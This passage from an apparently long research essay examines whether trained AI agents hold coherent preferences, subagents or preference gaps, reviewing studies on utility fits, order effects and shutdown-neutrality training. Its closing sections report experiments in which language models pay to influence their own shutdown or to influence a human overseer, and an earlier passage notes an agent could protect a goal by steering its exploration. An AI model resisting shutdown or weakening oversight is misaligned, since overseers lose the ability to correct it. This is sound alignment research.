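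Sharing can also make the program less coherent. Suppose the shared number applies to any swap that one member likes and the other dislikes. Training the program to give up mushroom for anchovy would then also raise its chance of giving up anchovy for mushroom to 50 per cent, if that offer never came up in training. A dealer could swap the pizzas back and forth and charge a small fee each time, although the original program would seldom have accepted either swap.

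If d is 0, training doesn't act on the choice, which supports Wentworth's claim about path-dependence that loses the agent nothing. If the program accepts only one offer in a thousand, the rate is about 90 times lower than when it accepts 10 per cent of them, because it so rarely finds out what accepting would earn. A program that never accepts never learns this, so an agent could in principle protect a goal by controlling what it tries, as Ngo suggests.

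Training doesn't require John's agreement, either. He loses a unit of utility every time the program accepts anchovy at home, and nothing compensates him. Training completes the pair's preferences in whatever way raises the total reward, even if that doesn't benefit both members as Wentworth and Lorell's contract does.

### Rewarding a gap on purpose

The trainer chose to reward the sum of David's and John's utilities but could have rewarded something else. Thornley proposes using this freedom to train agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths, even when one of the lives is slightly improved.

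A trainer can reward such behaviour by having an agent choose between the egg and the album twice, with no memory of its first choice. The first choice earns 1 point. The second earns 1 if it is different and 0.5 if it is the same. Always choosing the egg earns 1.5, while choosing at random with equal chances earns 1.75 on average. If the egg comes both with and without a dollar, the trainer reduces the points by a tenth whenever the agent takes the plain one. The agent then does best by choosing the album half the time and taking the dollar whenever it chooses the egg.

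The earlier argument against gaps assumed that each outcome always earns the same reward. It doesn't apply here, because the reward for an egg depends on what the agent chose before. The rewards still give a complete ranking, but of whole series of choices rather than of eggs and albums.

Whether the agent ends up with a gap depends on what it learns. If Turner is right, the reward may just strengthen a habit of choosing at random. If the agent instead learns to aim at the points, it has complete preferences and chooses randomly only because variety earns more. If it could remember its choices, it would alternate and earn 2. The restaurant problem also applies, since an agent that learned to choose randomly between eggs and albums might still have a firm preference between two things it never encountered in training.

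### Preferences about actions

Even if training produces complete preferences, they may not concern only the state of the world. An essay from May 2026 argues that they can also concern the agent's own actions or its whole history. In its main example, one trading program pursues only profit. A second does whatever the first would do if that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. A utility function can represent this rule by giving 1 for following it and 0 for breaking it. The second program has complete preferences, but it has no reason to break the law for profit.

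The essay also discusses how hard such agents would be to train. Feedback on results is often easier to get than feedback on actions. For example, a trader's profits are available daily, but a court may take years to rule on a trade. Training one agent for profit and a second to imitate its acceptable actions might roughly double the cost. The essay describes this as affordable, but acknowledges that the second agent wouldn't help if the first were already powerful enough to kill its makers. Companies racing each other might also skip training the second agent.

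*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives some reason for doubt, since it says that very few "natural" agents assign utility to actions. Its examples of such agents include a robot whose only goal is to twitch, but also people who follow moral rules. It also describes people who pursue good outcomes within such rules. The law-abiding trader is more like these people than like the twitching robot, so the rarity of purely action-based agents doesn't count for much against the trader.

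In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales suggests that it is sometimes more important to work out what goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop than to model how it makes decisions. The two traders illustrate this, since both satisfy completeness but only one would break the law.

### What would tell the views apart

To build on the pizza program, researchers could train an agent to stop refusing some profitable swaps, then offer it swaps left out of its training. If a single ranking fitted its choices among the new swaps, and fitted them better as training became more varied, that would favour the case for one goal. If it kept its old refusals even when researchers slightly improved the offer, that would favour the case for gaps in its preferences.

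Besides leftover refusals, shard theory predicts that cues unrelated to reward, such as the sight of a juice pouch, should change an agent's choices in a consistent way. One commenter also asked whether a shard would steer an agent away from contexts that activate opposing shards, as when someone's love of cigarettes keeps them from visiting a health-conscious friend. Finding this behavior in a trained network would be good evidence of a subagent, since a simple reflex wouldn't anticipate opposing shards.

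Kidd proposes revealing a decisive fact only at a network's last layer and checking whether earlier layers have prepared a separate plan for each possibility. He also expects larger networks to contain relatively more small circuits when a task is easy to divide. A commenter suggested varying how easily the task divides by having the network find the combined median of two batches of numbers. If the batches are far apart, the network needs only the highest number in the lower batch and the lowest in the higher one. The task becomes harder to divide as the batches overlap more.

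Researchers could test whether an agent aims at reward itself by telling it that the reward rule has changed and watching its next choices before any further training. An agent that aims at reward should adapt immediately if it believes them, while one that has only acquired habits should carry on until new rewards change those habits.

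## Evidence from trained systems

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers ask a trained model to choose between two options, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a pattern in the answers. The answers are often inconsistent, which can have several causes.

### Three explanations for mixed answers

Suppose a model chooses between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album 100 times and picks each 50 times. It may have a single ranking in which the two are about equal, with a random error in each judgment. It may instead have a preference gap and pick at random. Or its goal may depend on context, so that it picks the egg whenever the question mentions money and the album whenever it mentions family.

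Researchers can start to separate these by adding a dollar to the egg. The table shows how many times out of 100 the model should then pick the egg with the dollar.

| Explanation | Against the album | Against the egg alone | After sorting by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | More than 50, say 76 | Also 76 | No difference |
| Preference gap | 50 | 100 | No difference |
| Goal that depends on context | 50 | 100 | Always the egg in one context, always the album in the other |

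The first row assumes that each option has a separate error. If the model's valuation of the egg varies, the same error affects the egg with and without the dollar. The model will then always choose the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, but its choices between the egg and the album will still vary. This pattern looks like a gap in its preferences until someone offers a larger sum.

Thornley's definition of a gap as random choice needs this test to exclude noise. The definition also doesn't fit Wentworth's committee, which keeps whatever it has. To detect gaps of that kind, a researcher would have to give a model the egg and offer to trade it for the album, then do the reverse, and see whether the model refused both times. Asking a model which option it prefers when it has neither can't reveal these gaps.

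### How well one utility function fits

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues present the best-known evidence for a single goal in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each event an average utility and a random spread around it.

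In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately and cycles were rarer. If a model settled three comparisons by tossing coins, two of the eight possible results would be cycles, a rate of 25 per cent. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60 per cent of the time.

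Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the networks' internal activity with a linear formula, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. So the ranking is not just a product of the fitting method. But this result shows only that the activity contains information about the utilities, not that the network uses that information to choose.

Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They measured how confidently models chose between options, and found that larger models were more confident. But an agent that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences and no confidence, while an agent with a gap in its preferences may confidently pick one option out of habit. They also presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would seem evenly split on every pair.

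A good fit also does not rule out subagents. If a network contained several subagents and maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, one utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The results do count against a network whose subagents often produce cyclic preferences, as majority voting can.

Some of the findings suggest less coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers, and it fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. An agent that discounts this way and always counts the delay from the present will reverse some of its plans as the dates approach, as Ruth and Leo did. Larger models may therefore be more consistent about events but less consistent over time. Jackson and Yariv showed that a mind with many motives could produce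 such a curve, but language models could also have learned it from text by people, who tend to discount in the same way.

GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly. The fit to a utility function doesn't measure this inconsistency, because it only measures how consistent the choices are with each other.

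### Swapping the order of the options

*Do large language models rank moral values?* examined patterns in models' choices that the usual averaging hides. It gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and every pair was presented in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so chance variation between samples can't explain the results.

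A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, meaning that the model gave the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50 per cent in every pair. This is much better than chance. If each of the 21 comparisons among seven principles were a coin toss, a single ranking would fit about one set in 400. But the rankings were usually weak. Only eight sets had a probability of at least 90 per cent for the higher-ranked violation in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

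The study also tested whether a model might draw at random from several rankings. Suppose such a model picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and B over C 90 per cent of the time. At most 10 per cent of its draws lack the first preference and at most 10 per cent lack the second, so at least 80 per cent have both and rank A above C. A model that picked A over C only 60 per cent of the time would fit a single weak ranking but no mixture of rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture.

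Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or which comparisons contradicted it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order. A different ranking at another level of severity might be reasonable, because the stories are different, but the order of the options has no moral significance. These changes are inconsistencies in the models' output, not evidence of subagents with different values. They don't show that the models lack values either, since people's moral choices also change with order and framing.

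When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging can easily remove a cycle. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C, but picks C over A 60 per cent of the time when the options are in one order, which creates a cycle. If it picks A over C 90 per cent of the time in the other order, it picks A 65 per cent of the time on average, and the cycle disappears.

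Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so their low rate of cycles applies to averaged preferences, which no single user sees. Averaging is a sensible way to find a model's overall leaning, but it doesn't show how consistently individual answers follow it. The moral study is also limited because its models had to answer without reasoning first, and models that reason may reach different conclusions.

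Investment choices show a similar division. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of portfolios but often treated identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed.

Swapping the order of options is a poor test of preference gaps. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests completeness this way, asking each question twice with the options swapped. A model that always picks the first option would fail even if its answers had nothing to do with the options' value, and a model with a gap would pass if some habit led it to the same option each time. The study's tests of independence and continuity include an instruction to maximise money, so they measure how consistently a model follows an instruction, which may differ from how consistent it is without one.

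### Several rankings or several guesses

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) treat the inconsistency as a sign that one model contains many points of view. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they asked seven openly available models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four areas. Two areas called for judgment (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit), and two were factual (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). They used four wordings and both orders for each pair.

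They first tested whether one ranking with random errors could explain the answers. If so, a model that picks option A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models violated this condition too often for sampling error to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

Chawla and colleagues present this as a challenge to the assumption behind *Utility Engineering*, but their condition requires the errors to be equally large for every option. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues let the size of the errors differ between options. Suppose an egg is always slightly better than an album, and a mystery box is worth slightly less than the album on average but varies enormously in value. Someone with this ranking would pick the egg over the album almost every time, but the egg over the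 box only slightly more than half the time. These choices violate the condition even though the ranking stays the same.

In one of their examples, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. With independent errors of the kind Mazeika and colleagues assume, an agent always chooses the option with the higher average utility more than half the time, so no choice of spreads produces this cycle.

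Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that draws one of several rankings for each answer and adds some noise, like a committee that picks a member at random to decide each question. This model often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking did. The table shows the effective number of rankings for three of the models, which gives less weight to rarely used rankings.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
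|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The results on factual questions show why these rankings needn't belong to subagents. Accounting for GPT-OSS 20B's answers about city populations took about two rankings, and OLMo 3 7B's took nearly five, although the method becomes less reliable at five. A model presumably doesn't want one city to be larger than another, so these rankings are sets of guesses rather than goals, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

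In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used only one ranking, though the first test had found structured inconsistency there too. Something other than a mixture must explain those cases. The moral study is also evidence against a mixture, because most of its sets broke a condition that every mixture of rankings has to meet. A mixture can still predict better than one ranking, as it did for Chawla and colleagues, without accurately describing how the model chooses.

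These studies claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings. For these rankings to be subagents' preferences, something, such as the topic of a conversation, should determine which one applies, and that ranking should then govern a series of related choices. Answers to separate questions can't show this. None of the studies offered a model a series of trades, so they don't show whether a dealer could profit from cycles in its preferences.

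### A theory of subagents inside a network

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, start with the subagents and ask how they could combine. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is entirely theoretical. They represent each subagent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, such as the next word in a text. An outcome's utility to a subagent is the logarithm of the probability the subagent gives it. They chose this measure because language models learn by maximising the logarithm of the probability they give to real text.

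The whole network combines its members by logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average like the one Dietrich used for the two duellists' beliefs:

P(o) = P_1(o)^β_1 × … × P_n(o)^β_n ÷ Z,

where P_i(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, the weights β_i sum to one, and Z makes the final probabilities sum to one. Many networks add up scores for each possible output in their last layer and then convert the totals into probabilities, which amounts to the same thing.

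Lee and colleagues say a member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own. With only two possible outcomes, members who disagree can't all benefit. Each gains only if the outcome it already favours becomes more likely, and the combined probability lies between theirs. With three outcomes they sometimes can, as in this example with equal weights:

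| | Pizza | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Second member | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Ordinary average | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The pool makes both curry and soup unlikely because each dish has a member who strongly dislikes it. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51. Under the ordinary average, it falls to −0.81 because each member often gets the dish it likes least. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare ordinary averaging to choosing a dictator at random, which Ngo had earlier rejected for coalitions.

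The gains are less impressive than they seem, because they are measured against members who choose at random. On its own, the first member would serve curry 19 per cent of the time, although it likes pizza better. If it always served pizza, its utility would be −0.22 without the other member, well above what it gets from the pool. So the theorem doesn't show that subagents who already maximise their own utility would gain by joining.

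Lee and colleagues also prove that one can split any set of nonzero probabilities into any number of different members, so, as with the veto committee, finding such a split is no evidence that the network contains those parts. Even if a member benefits from joining a group, its own subagents may not.

Their result about personas concerns the "Waluigi effect", named after a video-game villain. People have reported that training a model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to get hostile answers from it. In the theory, "Luigi" is a member that favours good behaviour and "Waluigi" is one that favours the opposite. If Luigi gains weight but the network's overall probabilities must stay almost the same, something else has to offset the change.

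Suppose Luigi's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If Waluigi has an equal and opposite effect on the probabilities, raising its weight by 0.1 would cancel the change. But the weights must still sum to one, so some other member has to lose 0.2, and the overall probabilities stay the same only if that member treats all outcomes alike. The extra 0.1 for Luigi could instead come from a second helpful member, with Waluigi's weight unchanged. The theorem's simplest version rules this out by assuming that no aligned member loses weight. But it counts neutral members as aligned, so no member is left to lose the weight that Luigi and Waluigi gain. The conclusion therefore needs a neutral member whose weight can fall.

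Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small change to the network, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone. This would matter to developers if networks had such subagents. But they say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names and that their results don't identify a persona or circuit in any actual model. The paper shows what would follow if subagents combined in the way it assumes, but gives no evidence that they do.

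### Training preference gaps

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a trained system can have preference gaps, by building such a system. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so an agent can choose a short life or a long one. They wanted agents that choose between the two lengths at random but collect as many coins as they can in either.

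They had each agent repeat the same grid 64 times without remembering earlier attempts, and multiplied its reward on attempt i by

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k),

where n is how many times it has already chosen a life of that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ was 0.9. If an agent has chosen a long life seven times and a short life three times, the multiplier is 0.81 for another long life and about 1.23 for a short one. Thornley and colleagues also divided each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a life of that length, so that long lives didn't earn more just because they offered better coins.

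Their measure of neutrality is 1 if an agent splits its choices evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to neural networks on grids they had never seen and to a small language model that chose from a written list of actions. A later version used two larger language models and tasks such as writing a policy memo. The table compares the trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with the original models, and the other agents with agents trained with an ordinary reward.

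| Agent | Neutrality of comparison agent | Neutrality after training for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent on one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Neural network (PPO method) | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Neural network (A2C method) | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training produced agents that almost always chose the same length. This agrees with the argument that training on a single reward discourages random choice. Thornley points out that if an agent can always tell what situation it is in, at least one of the best policies never randomises, which is why the experiments hide the agent's earlier choices from it.

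The new reward did not make the neural networks worse at collecting coins. On unseen grids they collected about 74 per cent of what was available for the length they chose. The ordinary agents collected 67 and 64 per cent, though they had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing lengths at random kept those networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

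Random choice alone could be noise, so the results should be checked with the dollar test. In one experiment, Thornley and colleagues varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times the value of the other, this time without adjusting the rewards for the difference. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. However, an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89 per cent of the time. They also trained new agents for each value, so the experiment shows which rewards produce random choice, but not how an already trained agent responds when an option improves.

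The language-model test by Cullen and colleagues comes closer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on coins worth up to 25, then tested it on 1,000 questions with coins worth between 30 and 55. It chose a long life 436 times and a short one 564 times, and whichever it chose, it always took the best coin available in that life. Its neutrality averaged 0.97 over the individual questions, so it must have been fairly evenly split on most of them, even though the coin values varied. A better coin settled its choice between lives of the same length but not between lives of different lengths, which is the pattern a preference gap should produce.

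The test covered only one direction, since the long life always offered the better coin. The model was also trained with a reward designed to produce this behaviour, and it may have learned to aim for the reward itself. Even so, this is the clearest preference gap in any of these studies, and it can be explained without subagents, because a single network trained on a single reward learned to choose at random.

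### Paying to avoid shutdown

Thornley's theory predicts that an agent with such gaps won't give anything up to influence when it shuts down. The later experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested this with questions unlike those in training. In one question, a model has to draft a mayor's speech and can spend time making an early shutdown less likely.

| | Do nothing | Influence shutdown |
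|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 60% | 30% |
| Score if shutdown is early | 4 | 3 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 8 |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

As in Thornley's paperclip example, a model that maximised its expected score would influence the shutdown, while a neutral one would do nothing. Over 500 such questions, training for variety reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Extra randomness alone would have moved both models towards 50 per cent, so it doesn't explain these reductions.

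In an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but this would weaken human oversight. The model influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 47 per cent of the time with the new reward.

These results only partly support the prediction, because a neutral agent would never sacrifice anything to influence shutdown. How often the larger models do so also depends on how their designers turn probabilities into actions. Influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on fewer than 1 per cent of questions for Qwen and on none for Llama, so either model would almost never choose it if it always gave its most likely answer. If Qwen instead drew answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, it would still choose to influence shutdown about three times in ten.
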